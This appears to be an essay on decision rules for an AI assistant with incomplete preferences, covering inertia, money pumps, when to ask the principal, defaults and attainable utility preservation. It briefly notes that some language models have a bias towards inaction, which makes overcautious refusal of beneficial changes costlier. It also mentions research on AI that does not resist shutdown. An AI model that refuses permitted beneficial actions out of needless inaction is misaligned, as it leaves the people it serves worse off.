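The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth once used vetoes to explain why incomplete preferences could be sensible. In his essay *Why Subagents?*, he argued that if nobody can exploit a system with incomplete preferences, it can be viewed as a committee of members with complete preferences, any of whom can veto a trade. The inert assistant fits this description, with one member for each admissible weighting.

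Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such a committee would do better by giving up some of its vetoes. In its example, John and David share a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They therefore never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni.

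John and David could sign a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees to allow a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to allow a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so their shared preferences are complete. The trips have the same structure, with (5, 5) as mushroom, (8, 3) as anchovy and (6, 6) as pepperoni.

A simple contract can be unfair if one kind of offer is much more common. Suppose the traveller's assistant sees four coach offers for every hotel offer, each for a different trip. If it accepted all five, the traveller would gain 10 points for cheapness and lose 5 for comfort, a net loss of half a point if cheapness has a weight of 0.3 and comfort 0.7. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If the assistant accepts every hotel offer but each coach offer with only a one-in-four chance, the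 traveller gains on average one point each for cheapness and comfort, which is better than refusing everything under every admissible weighting.

This is a serious problem for inertia. If the assistant applied the inertia rule to its choice of policy instead of to each offer, and judged policies by their average results, the rule would require it to stop being inert.

The argument depends on what offers will come. If the hotel offers never arrive, the traveller has accepted less comfort and received nothing for it. One reader of *Why Not Subagents?* raised the case of irreversible changes. Two people who each want to live would not agree to a trade in which one dies and the other is saved, because no later trade could reverse it. Wentworth accepted that the argument weakens when a needed trade has no chance of happening. An assistant should therefore be more reluctant to rely on later gains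 when deleting files than when changing hotels.

Another reader pointed out that randomising still misses some improvements. If coach and hotel offers for the same trip arrived one after the other, an assistant that accepted a quarter of coach offers would make both changes only a quarter of the time. Wentworth replied that the contract only has to be better than keeping every veto, not the best one possible.

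The policy is better on average, but it can still serve a traveller badly on a particular trip. Someone who values comfort might spend a week on uncomfortable coaches because the policy gives better results over a year. This matters less for someone who travels every week than for someone who takes one holiday a year.

### Choosing whole plans

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, replying to *Why Not Subagents?*, argued that the fault lies in considering each trade separately. He had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, so he had an interest in showing that such preferences need not be wasteful. Under his Caprice rule, an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every one of the agent's utilities and better by at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the rest.

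Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops this idea into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent following the rule compares whole plans, discards any that is worse than another available plan, and follows any of those left. If several plans are still acceptable later, the agent avoids any that was worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen, and that this also holds for a wide class of uncertain choices.

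In the trip example, the traveller's assistant has four plans, which lead to (5, 5), (8, 3), (3, 8) and (6, 6). Petersen's rule discards (5, 5) because (6, 6) beats it. The remaining three are unranked against each other, so the rule permits any of them. If the assistant also applied inertia to whole plans, it would have to choose (6, 6), the only plan that beats the booking by every weighting. It would then avoid the loss without deciding how thrifty the traveller should be.

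### When the next offer is uncertain

Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which trades will be available. When John and David decide whether to accept an anchovy pizza, nobody has told them whether they will be able to swap it for pepperoni. Thornley replied that the agent can use probabilities. If the assistant accepts the coach on Monday and plans to accept a better hotel should one be offered, it is choosing a gamble between (8, 3) and (6, 6). With a probability q of a hotel offer, the average scores are

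6.5 − 0.5q with a weight of 0.7, and 4.5 + 1.5q with a weight of 0.3.

Both exceed the booking's 5 when q is above one-third. An inert assistant that planned ahead in this way would therefore accept the coach if it thought a hotel offer was at least 50 per cent likely. The drawback is that the traveller may be left with (8, 3) if no offer comes. The assistant must also keep to its plan if the offer comes, because moving from (8, 3) to (6, 6) is an improvement under only some weightings.

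Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to stick to earlier plans. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) assumes for most of his argument that a rational choice depends only on the options a person can still reach, not on those they gave up earlier. He uses this and several other assumptions to build a series of offers in which a far-sighted person with incomplete preferences pays for something they could have kept for free.

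In terms of trips, a company would offer to replace the (5, 5) booking with (4.9, 4.9), then (4.8, 4.8), then (8, 3), then (7.9, 2.9). Accepting any offer ends the series. The reasoning runs backwards from the end:

- At the last offer, the traveller might take (7.9, 2.9) or keep the booking, since the two are unranked.
- At the third, refusing (8, 3) could lead to the slightly worse (7.9, 2.9) and could not lead to anything better than (8, 3), so a cautious traveller accepts.
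- At the second, the choice is therefore between (4.8, 4.8) and (8, 3), and the traveller might take either.
- At the first, refusing (4.9, 4.9) could lead to (4.8, 4.8) and could not lead to anything better than (4.9, 4.9), so the traveller accepts it at once.

An inert assistant would refuse all four offers, because it can predict that it will keep the booking at the end. Gustafsson's assumption implies that choosing otherwise at that point would not be irrational, so a person could not count on their own inertia. But he is asking what rationality requires of people. A designer can build an assistant that reliably follows its rule, whether or not rationality requires it to.

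### Does planning complete the preferences after all?

Wentworth's other objection is that choosing a plan at the start just makes the agent's preferences complete sooner. Once the agent has settled on a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. If it acts that way from the first step, he sees little practical value in the fact that it could have chosen a different plan.

Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule has not come to prefer hay. If someone offered it the same choice again, it might go to the water. Petersen also considers agents that meet options they had never thought of. Their past choices can then narrow what they may do next, but he proves a limit to this. If the options fall into groups, with every pair comparable within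 a group and no pair comparable across groups, at least as many options stay open as there are groups.

That limit does not apply to the traveller, because the trips don't separate into such groups. A trip that scores (2, 2) is worse than both (5, 5) and (8, 3), yet those two trips cannot be compared with each other.

For an assistant, the main issue is how long a plan lasts, because a longer plan wastes less but leaves less for the traveller to decide. If the assistant chooses (6, 6) for one trip, an observer who assumed a fixed weight would infer that the weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the assistant made the same inference, it would have narrowed the traveller's range without hearing anything from the traveller. It can avoid this by starting each trip with the full range. But some improvements, such as the one from accepting a quarter of the coach offers, only appear across many trips.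 To capture those, the assistant needs a plan for the whole year, which settles most of the traveller's trade-offs between money and comfort in advance.

### When there is no harmless way to wait

So far the booking has stayed as good as it was while the assistant waited. In other settings the situation gets worse in the meantime, or someone is harmed if nobody acts.

The inertia rule handles some cases easily. Suppose a self-driving car is heading for a fallen tree and could pass it on either side. Driving straight on is worse by every weighting, so the rule requires a change, though it does not pick a side. Once the car starts to move left, continuing left becomes the status quo, and the car will not switch to the right unless that becomes better by every weighting. This inertia is useful, because a car that chose a side at random at every moment could weave back and forth until it hit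 the tree.

Donated organs are a harder case. Wang explains that sending livers further makes them available to sicker patients, but the longer journey raises the risk of damage while the organ has no blood supply. Leaving a liver unused is presumably worse by every weighting than giving it to either of two suitable patients. The rule therefore requires someone to allocate the liver but doesn't determine who should get it, and the liver becomes less useful with every hour of delay. One policy that Wang describes ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. This is quick because people have settled the trade-off before an organ arrives.

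An assistant that waits can do more damage when waiting looks safe. Suppose an unconscious patient's values permit a weight of 0.3 to 0.7 on survival, with the rest on living independently afterwards. The patient's present condition, if it lasts, scores 5 on survival and 5 on independence, or (5, 5). Immediate treatment scores (8, 3), because it improves the chance of survival but may cause disability. If the patient collapses before treatment, late treatment scores (6, 1) and no treatment scores (2, 2).

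An assistant that took the patient's present condition as its status quo would refuse immediate treatment. If the patient then collapsed, the assistant would approve late treatment, which is better than no treatment by every weighting. The patient would end up with (6, 1), which is worse by every weighting than the (8, 3) the assistant had refused.

A better assistant would include the risk of collapse in its baseline. If that risk is p, waiting and treating only after a collapse has an average score of

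5 − 2.5p with a weight of 0.3, and 5 − 0.5p with a weight of 0.7.

Immediate treatment scores 4.5 and 6.5 under the two weightings, so it beats waiting under both when p is above 20 per cent. Inertia therefore allows the assistant to act early if it is confident that p is above that level. But suppose the evidence supports any figure from 10 to 40 per cent. Bewley's rule requires an improvement at every figure, and at 10 per cent waiting scores 4.75 with the lower weight, against 4.5 for immediate treatment. The assistant therefore waits, and between one and four in ten such patients collapse and end up worse off than if they had been treated early.

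Defenders of inertia could reply that the other patients avoid a treatment that might have disabled them. This benefit is a reason to weigh the two groups of patients against each other, which the rule does not do. It would still require waiting if collapse were fatal in most cases and the extra disability slight, provided that some admissible combination of values and beliefs favoured waiting. There is also little reason to give the status quo special protection here, because it is an illness that nobody chose.

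### What inertia costs people

In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), the economist Benjamin Handel studied a large American employer that changed its health plans and made all its staff choose again. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their existing plan, even though premiums changed considerably. Handel estimated that inertia cost the average employee about $2,000 a year. For some employees, one plan had become worse than another no matter how much medical care they needed, but only about 11 per cent of those employees who were in the worse plan switched in the first year.

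We should not expect an inert assistant to lose as much. People may fail to switch because they don't read the letter, dislike forms or never compare the prices, and these reasons might not apply to software. When the current plan was worse than another in every case, the inertia rule would have required the assistant to switch, which would have prevented the clearest losses in Handel's study.

The losses that do carry over come from real trade-offs. Suppose a client's current plan costs $1,000 a year more than an alternative but saves $2,000 in a year of serious illness, and the client judges plans by their average cost. If the chance of serious illness is between 10 and 40 per cent, the current plan saves $200 to $800 a year on average, which is less than the extra $1,000, so the assistant should switch. If the chance is between 30 and 60 per cent, the plan saves $600 to $1,200, so the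 two plans are unranked and the assistant keeps the current one. If the true chance is 30 per cent, keeping it costs the client an average of $400 a year. The assistant can reduce such losses by narrowing the range, for example by looking at past medical bills. A model that also had a bias towards inaction, as some language models do, would lose the client more than the rule requires.

Economists disagree about how much human inertia to count as a loss. *Choices Without Preferences* treats keeping the status quo as one rational way to act on incomplete preferences. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, criticises the usual alternative, in which a person's preferences change with what they own. Mandler argues that if preferences change in this way, economists cannot tell whether a decision made the person better or worse off, because the person has different standards before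 and after the trade. If preferences are stable but incomplete, economists can at least identify the changes that would be better by every admissible weighting. An estimate like Handel's $2,000 may therefore include some reasonable refusals as well as many unreasonable ones.

Sellers can also take advantage of an assistant's inertia. The newspaper subscriber from earlier pays £120 a year, and her values allow her to value the paper at anything from £80 to £160. Her assistant will cancel only when cancelling is better at every one of those valuations, so the publisher can raise the price to £160 without losing her. If she had no subscription, the same assistant would not buy one for more than £80. A publisher that understood this could sell the first year cheaply and then raise the price a little at each renewal. An assistant that used a fixed valuation of £120 would cancel once the price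 rose above that.

Still, making everyone quicker to switch does not always help the group. When Handel simulated a reduction in inertia, employees chose better plans for themselves at the existing premiums. But more of the healthier employees then left the most generous plan, which raised its premium for those who remained, and the staff as a whole ended up worse off.

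## When is asking better than leaving things alone?

An inert assistant could avoid many of these losses by asking its principal. But the traveller has to stop and think about the question, and an offer may lapse before they reply. If the traveller has a preference that the assistant doesn't know, the assistant can weigh the interruption and the risk of delay against the value of the answer. If the traveller has no preference, the answer's value is harder to judge, because they may form a preference only in response to the question.

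### What an answer is worth

Suppose the traveller has a fixed weight on cheapness, and the assistant thinks it is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. The assistant can keep the (5, 5) booking, swap it for (8, 3) without asking, or ask first and swap only if the weight is 0.7. The average scores are:

- keep the booking: 5
- swap without asking: (6.5 + 4.5) / 2 = 5.5
- ask first: (6.5 + 5) / 2 = 5.75, less the cost of asking.

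An inert assistant that treats both possible weights as admissible would keep the booking if it didn't ask, so it should ask if the burden of asking is less than 0.75. An assistant that goes by averages would swap without asking, so it should ask only if that burden is less than 0.25. The inert assistant has more reason to ask because it does worse without an answer.

The value of an answer also depends on how good the assistant's guess is. Let p be the chance that the weight is 0.7. Leaving aside the burden of asking, asking improves on keeping the booking by 1.5p and on swapping by 0.5(1 − p). Both figures are 0.375 when p is 0.25. When p is 0.9, asking improves on swapping by only 0.05, so an assistant that goes by averages should usually swap without asking. An inert assistant would still gain 1.35 by asking, because it would otherwise keep the booking as long as the weight might be 0.3.

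### Choosing what to ask about

A task can raise far more questions than anyone would want to answer. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shows how a robot could find the few that matter. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into three groups. It may change free features, such as its own position, and must never change locked ones, such as a vase the user has told it not to touch. The rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. This is stricter than the inertia rule, because the robot leaves an unknown feature alone however much it would gain by changing it.

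In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route would dirty a clean carpet. On the next fastest, the robot has to move a box, which might contain something fragile, and open a closed door. On a slower route, it has to move a different box and open the same door. The slowest route avoids all the boxes but still goes through the door. The robot doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, move the boxes or open the door, so at first it has no route it can safely take.

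To find out which features are worth asking about, the robot works through imaginary answers:

1. If the user allowed everything, the robot would cross the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. If the carpet were locked, it would move the first box and open the door, so both of these are relevant.
3. If the carpet and the first box were locked, it would move the second box, which is therefore relevant too.
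4. If the carpet and both boxes were locked, it would walk round the boxes and open the door, which adds nothing new.

The room also contains a third box and another door, but the robot does not need to ask about them because it would not change them whatever the user said. Each of the four relevant features can be locked or unlocked, which gives 16 combinations. The method skips 11 of these because plans it has already found cover them.

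The robot can ask only one question, about a limited number of features, so it then has to choose which of the relevant features to ask about. Suppose the four routes to the switch take 10, 14, 16 and 20 steps. The user has already allowed the robot to open the door, so it can reach the switch in 20 steps, and it may ask about one more feature.

| Ask about | Worst case | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
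| The carpet | The user says no, but would have let the robot move the first box | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| The first box | The user says no, but would have let the robot cross the carpet | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| The second box | The user says no, but would have let the robot cross the carpet | 20 − 10 = 10 |

The last column shows the robot's regret, which is how much worse it does than if it had asked the best question of the same size. In general, the worst-case regret of a question q is

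max over q′ and C of [u(q′, C) − u(q, C)],

where C is the set of changes the user would really allow, q′ is any other question about the same number of features, and u is the value of the best safe plan after the answer. The robot asks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which here is about the carpet. If it could ask about two things, it would choose the carpet and the first box, with a worst case of 4 extra steps.

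Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. In every case, their method matched an exhaustive search by finding a question with the smallest possible worst-case regret, and it needed much less computation. A simpler greedy method did about as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, and even random questions did well when it could ask about nearly all ten. Their method's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

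In another experiment, the robot could also ask whether it might open a door if it closed it afterwards. With the greedy method, it asked only whether it could open the door and whether it had to close it. With the minimax-regret method, it asked about the door and the carpet, because permission to leave the door open would save only one step. An assistant likewise should not take up its principal's attention asking for permissions that would save it almost nothing.

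An assistant that can't estimate the odds could also use regret to decide whether to ask. In the trip example, keeping the booking could leave the traveller 1.5 points short of the best choice, and swapping could leave them 0.5 short. Asking only inconveniences the traveller, so the assistant should ask if that inconvenience amounts to less than 0.5 points. However, the method doesn't account for missing preferences, because the user in Zhang's model always answers yes or no, and a traveller who cannot rank two trips has neither answer to give.

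### When no plan is safe yet

A robot may have to ask several questions before it can act. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, had a robot ask about one feature at a time until it either found a safe plan or proved that none existed. In the room with the switch, if the user refuses both the carpet and the door, asking about the boxes is pointless.

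The order of the questions affects how many the robot has to ask. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has two plans that share a requirement. We can imagine that both routes go through the same door, after which one crosses a carpet and the other requires moving a box. The user has a 50 per cent chance of allowing the door and a 60 per cent chance of allowing each of the others. Starting with the door takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal there rules out both plans. Starting with the carpet or the box, which the user is more likely to allow, takes an average of 2.24.

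The best order for the questions changes if the user has a 90 per cent chance of allowing the door but only a 10 per cent chance each of allowing the carpet and the box. There is then probably no safe plan, and the assistant would know this once the user had refused both the carpet and the box. Starting with either takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 for starting with the door.

For larger problems, the robot keeps two kinds of list. The first lists the permissions each plan needs. If at least one permission is refused for every plan, no plan is safe. The second lists the smallest sets of refusals that would block every plan. If at least one permission in each set is granted, some plan is safe. The robot asks the question that should make the most progress on both kinds of list. In simulated grids with up to 14 carpets, this method needed nearly as few questions as the best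 possible strategy. Finding the best strategy took about 41 seconds of computing per question with 14 carpets, while approximations like this one were much faster.

If the robot proves that no safe plan exists, it stops and tells the user. This is more useful than silently leaving things alone, because a user who hears nothing can't tell whether the assistant found a problem, failed, or never started.

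### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

We have assumed so far that the principal always answers correctly. Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which the person can make mistakes. A robot can carry out a new option, defer to the person, or do nothing. It estimates the person's utilities from their stated preferences, and its payoff is the person's true utility from the result.

If the person never makes mistakes, asking always gets the better of the two options, so on average it does at least as well as always acting or always doing nothing. This is why asking scored 5.75 in the trip example, before any deduction for asking, while swapping scored 5.5 and keeping the booking scored 5.

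Now suppose the person compares the options with some random error. Let m be the robot's average estimate of the gain from the new option, k the standard deviation of its estimate, and e the standard deviation of the person's errors. If both follow bell curves, the paper's formulas imply that deferring improves on doing nothing by

mΦ(m/S) + (k²/S)φ(m/S), with S = √(k² + e²),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For the trip, the possible gains of 1.5 and −0.5 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. With a bell curve that has the same average and spread, the formula gives the following gains over keeping the booking.

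| Assistant's uncertainty (k) | Traveller's errors (e) | Gain from swapping | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

An assistant that is certain can only lose by deferring to a traveller who makes mistakes, but an uncertain one gains by deferring unless the mistakes are large. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that assistants need to track their own uncertainty. They simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone preferences. The robot never deferred when it relied on a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would. It sometimes deferred when it used any of three methods that estimate uncertainty, which differed little in their results. An overconfident assistant will therefore ask too little, even if it cares only about what its principal wants.

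If an assistant is penalised for sending messages and is already certain of the answer, it never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes, because it expects the reply only to confirm what it believes. Benavoli and colleagues infer that people who value their role as supervisors shouldn't penalise an assistant for sending messages. But the interruption still takes up the traveller's time, and an assistant that ignored this would ask about everything it was unsure of.

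Some companies might want more messages than their customers do. Benavoli and colleagues describe a "corporate" strategy, in which the robot proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept instead of whatever would help most. It could offer to swap the (5, 5) trip for (5.1, 5.1), then (5.2, 5.2), and so on, taking ten messages to reach (6, 6). The researchers note that most companies now offer some form of pay-per-use for language models, and so earn more when people use them often.

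### When the person cannot rank the options

Benavoli and colleagues then give the person several utilities and assume that the person keeps the status quo unless the new option is better. If the person makes no mistakes, neither acting nor doing nothing is better than deferring according to every utility. If the person makes mistakes, an assistant that is certain about the person's utilities again does worse by deferring, while for an uncertain assistant the result depends on the case. These results hold only if the person may answer that the options are incomparable, because forcing a choice makes a rational person look error-prone.

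However, being undominated is only a weak reason to choose an option. Suppose the assistant knows that the traveller's values permit any weight from 0.3 to 0.7. If it asks about the (8, 3) trip, the traveller keeps the booking, as they would if it did nothing. If it swaps without asking, the traveller gets a trip that is unranked against the booking. None of the three moves dominates another, but if asking has any downside, it is worse than doing nothing.

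An assistant will rarely be certain that a preference is missing. Let h be the chance that it is missing, and suppose that otherwise the weight is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. Asking then improves on keeping the booking by an average of 0.75(1 − h), before subtracting the burden of the question. Even if h is 80 per cent, an inert assistant should ask if that burden is less than 0.15.

This calculation assumes that a traveller with no ranking says so and keeps the booking. But many people with no ranking will still pick an answer when asked.

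### How a question can shape the answer

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that people often construct a preference when they have to choose, and that doing so can be rational. They cite a study in which almost a quarter of undergraduates were unsure whether they would join a retirement plan, and a third were unsure whether they would donate their organs. People who are unsure look for clues in how someone presents the choice.

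The wording is one clue. People rate a medical treatment more highly if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive than if they hear that 10 per cent die. This can be reasonable even though both descriptions mean the same thing. Speakers tend to talk about survival when a treatment saves more lives than the usual one, so a listener can infer that the treatment is good. The effect weakens when experimenters block this inference.

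A default can also imply a recommendation. Participants who heard that policymakers had made organ donation the default were more likely to think the policymakers favoured it. An assistant that writes "I'll switch you to the cheaper trip unless you object" may therefore seem to recommend the switch, which misleads the traveller if the assistant has found no reason to prefer the cheaper trip.

People's preferences can also depend on which other options they see. In one experiment, participants set salaries for two programmers who had used an invented programming language. One had better grades but had written only 10 programs in the language, while the other had written 70. Participants who saw only one candidate offered more, on average, to the programmer with better grades, but those who saw both offered more to the experienced one. Someone who sees only the candidate with 10 programs can't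 know that 10 is a small number.

In another experiment, participants chose between sound systems with invented features, seeing only two at a time. About a third of them tended to choose in a circle, taking A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each pair had given them a different idea of what a normal value was. An assistant that asks about three unfamiliar trips in pairs could get circular answers that would not help it choose one.

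Many of these experiments used unfamiliar or invented options, so they mostly show what people do when they lack information. They are weaker evidence about a traveller who knows both trips well and is still torn. McKenzie and colleagues expect wording and defaults to influence people much less if they have already formed a view, so they suggest helping people learn about their options before the choice arises. They also recommend replacing hints with explicit information. An assistant could describe what the traveller would save and give up, say how comfortable a typical trip is, and say that it has no recommendation.

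The question may also prompt the traveller to think the matter through and form a view. This is a good outcome, and the assistant should act on the answer, because the traveller has the authority to settle the trade-off even if the assistant does not. The assistant would be wrong only to assume that the answer reveals a preference the traveller already had. It can sometimes test that assumption by rewording the question. If a traveller accepts an offer to "save £60" but declines the same offer when it is described as "giving up a reclining seat", the assistant still doesn't know what the seat is worth to them.

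### Requiring an answer or setting a default

Economists have studied a similar choice in retirement saving, where an employer can set a default or make each employee decide. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examined a large American financial company that had done both. Until late 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the company's savings plan. The company enrolled later hires only if they telephoned to join.

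Three months after starting work, 69 per cent of those who had to answer had joined, compared with 41 per cent of those who had to telephone. The second group took 30 months to reach the level that the first had reached in three. After 42 months, the gap had shrunk to 5 percentage points.

On average, employees who had to answer chose savings rates similar to those the others had reached after 30 months, and their choices were no more erratic once the researchers allowed for age, pay, sex and marital status. This suggests that the form mostly revealed preferences people already had or would have formed on their own, rather than pushing them into arbitrary answers. But the study compared people hired in different years, and the company changed other features of the plan at the same time. Carroll and colleagues believe these changes made the plan more attractive, so the true effect of requiring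 an answer may be larger. The company also added at least 50 cents to each dollar an employee saved, up to a limit, which gave most people a good reason to join. We should expect less agreement between early and late answers when the options are hard to compare.

Carroll and colleagues also built a model of when to require an answer. Each employee has an ideal savings rate and loses more the further the default is from it. Changing the rate takes effort, and some employees put it off longer than is good for them. Requiring an answer works best if people tend to procrastinate and their ideal rates vary widely. A default works better if one rate suits nearly everyone, or if people know less about the options than whoever sets the default. Carroll and colleagues therefore favour asking employees how much to save but setting a default for how to invest the money.

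A simplified example shows why variety matters. Suppose answering takes £30 worth of effort, and people who don't have to answer put it off for a year. For some, the default is badly wrong and costs £10 a month, so they lose £120 and then spend the £30, for a total of £150. For others, the default is nearly right and costs only £1 a month, or £12 over the year. If the groups are equal in size, a default costs £81 per person on average, so requiring an answer is better. If only one person in ten is in the first group, the average falls to £25.80, and the default is better.

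An assistant usually serves one person, but it can still use this reasoning by treating its uncertainty about that person like the variety among employees. The reasoning does not extend to missing preferences, because everyone in the model has an ideal rate. If a newspaper subscriber's values don't rank renewing against cancelling, she loses nothing by staying with the default, so requiring her to answer only gives her extra work.

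A weaker prompt may achieve little. Carroll and colleagues studied 1,503 employees of another company who had not joined its plan and had been sent a survey about saving. Of the 123 who completed it, 3.3 per cent (about four people) joined within four months, compared with 3.7 per cent of those who didn't reply. The first group is small, but there is no sign that thinking about the plan led anyone to join. Making it easier to answer worked better. When employees could join by signing and posting a card with the options already filled in, or by using a simple web page, participation rose by 10 to 25 percentage points. An assistant could likewise offer a one-tap reply, although a pre-filled answer may look like a recommendation.

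### When nobody replies

Even a compulsory question needs a default for people who don't answer. At the company that required new employees to return a form, about 5 per cent never did, despite reminders. The company left them out of the plan, a default it had not publicised.

An assistant faces the same problem when the traveller is on a long flight and the offer expires tonight. Let r be the chance of a reply in time, and suppose again that the weight on cheapness is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. If the assistant keeps the booking unless it hears back, asking scores an average of 5 + 0.75r, minus the burden of asking. Even with no burden, asking is better than swapping without asking only if r is above two-thirds. If the assistant instead swaps unless the traveller objects, asking scores 5.5 + 0.25r, minus the same burden, which is higher whenever a reply is uncertain.

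The second policy has a higher average because the swap is a good bet at these odds, but it breaks the inertia rule. If the traveller's preference is missing, the assistant has replaced the booking with a trip that is no better and treated silence as consent.

It helps to ask before the principal becomes unavailable. The robots in Zhang's 2018 tests asked their one question before they moved. Similarly, an assistant could ask a traveller before a flight what it may change while they are in the air. A patient who arrives unconscious can't answer, so an assistant without earlier instructions must choose some other way.

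### The burden of repeated questions

If a preference is unknown but stable, the assistant can use one answer many times. Suppose that carefully asking how much weight the traveller gives to a low price takes 2 points of effort, which is far too much for one trip. At the original odds, the answer improves on swapping by 0.25 points per trip, so the total gain exceeds the effort after more than eight similar trips. For an inert assistant, which would otherwise keep every booking, the gain is 0.75 points per trip, so three trips are enough.

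If the preference is missing, the principal's answer settles only that trip. The assistant has to ask again next week, and it can't work out a fixed weight from the answers, however many it gets.

Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. If a tired traveller gives the wrong answer one time in four, asking about the original swap yields 5.5 on average, no better than swapping without asking. The assistant can reduce the burden by grouping its questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if the same answer must apply to every box, the robot only needs to ask about one.

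A traveller who has no fixed trade-off between comfort and price can still say how the assistant should handle such cases. They might allow it to give up some comfort for a large enough saving, or tell it never to change a hotel without asking. The assistant can still rely on this answer next week, because it is an instruction rather than an estimate of the traveller's preferences.

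## Are there workable rules between inaction and arbitrary choice?

If the assistant has no such instruction and no time to ask, it has options besides refusing the (8, 3) trip or tossing a coin. It could try to keep both trips available, require less agreement among the traveller's weightings when little is at stake, or make the swap and let the traveller undo it.

### Keeping options open

Suppose the (8, 3) offer expires tonight. The traveller can cancel either trip for free all week, and the company will keep selling the original (5, 5) trip at the same price. An inert assistant refuses the swap, so tomorrow the traveller will have only the (5, 5) trip to choose from. If the assistant had made the swap, the traveller could have chosen either trip.

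Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, study a person who follows the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." They call this cautious deferral, though it means postponing a choice, not handing it to someone else. The person chooses between menus, which are sets of options to pick from later. One way to value a menu is to record the best score that each weighting could get from it:

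- the booking alone: 5 with a weight of 0.7, and 5 with a weight of 0.3
- the (8, 3) trip alone: 6.5 and 4.5
- both trips: 6.5 and 5.

Having both trips available is at least as good as having either trip alone under both weightings, so the assistant makes the swap. If the (8, 3) trip stayed on sale and the booking were irreplaceable, the assistant would keep the booking. Its choice depends on which trip would disappear, not on which one the traveller holds.

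Koida (2018), in *Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space*, works out when an extra option is worth having. Someone who can't decide between sunscreen and an umbrella would like to keep both until the weather is clear. In Koida's theory, adding an option to a menu has value exactly when no option already on the menu, and no random mixture of those options, is at least as good by every utility. A trip that scores (5, 4) would therefore add nothing to the booking. Koida also proves that, if this condition and some standard ones hold, the conflicting tastes that make a person indecisive are the same ones that make flexibility valuable. An assistant could therefore use one set of weightings both to tell when its principal is undecided and to judge which options are worth keeping open. Koida notes that one person might choose menus on behalf of another,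 which is close to an assistant's position.

This rule reduces the loss from refusing changes one at a time when they would be good together. In the earlier example, an inert assistant turned down a cheap coach on Monday and a better hotel on Wednesday, although the two together would have given (6, 6). If the traveller can rebook the train, an assistant that keeps options open takes the coach on Monday and can still reach (6, 6) on Wednesday.

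However, cautious deferral is hard to confine to the choices that call for it. Under assumptions common in this literature, Pejsachowicz and Toussaert find that even the slightest indecision makes a person who follows the rule favour flexibility everywhere. This conflicts with self-control. A traveller trying to stop gambling might want the assistant to leave casino hotels off the list. An assistant that applied the rule to all the traveller's choices would never count the shorter list as an improvement, even if the traveller's only unranked options were two trains.

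The assistant might also hoard options. If the traveller can't rank five hotels and all of them allow free cancellation, the assistant has a reason to book all five, and other guests may then find them full. The rule may also give no answer when keeping an option open has a drawback. Suppose returning to the original trip would take 0.1 off its score under both weightings. Making the swap then gives a menu that scores 6.5 under one weighting and 4.9 under the other, which is unranked against the booking's score of 5 under both.

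Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, raise a more basic objection. Postponing a choice is useful if the person will be able to rank the options later, but some options may never become comparable. In one version of their model, a vegetarian has a menu with one vegetarian dish and chicken. She doesn't mind if turkey is added, but adding a second vegetarian dish that she can't compare with the first makes the menu worse for her, because she has to make a choice she finds unpleasant. Arlegi and colleagues assume this burden and do not measure it. But if they are right, the assistant needs to know whether the traveller is likely to form a preference by the end of the week, as well as which trips will still be on sale.

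### Attainable utility preservation

AI researchers have developed a related method for agents whose designers may have given them the wrong goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call it attainable utility preservation. The agent earns a reward for its task and pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue other goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

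Here R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal i afterwards, counting later rewards slightly less. The sums run over all the other goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

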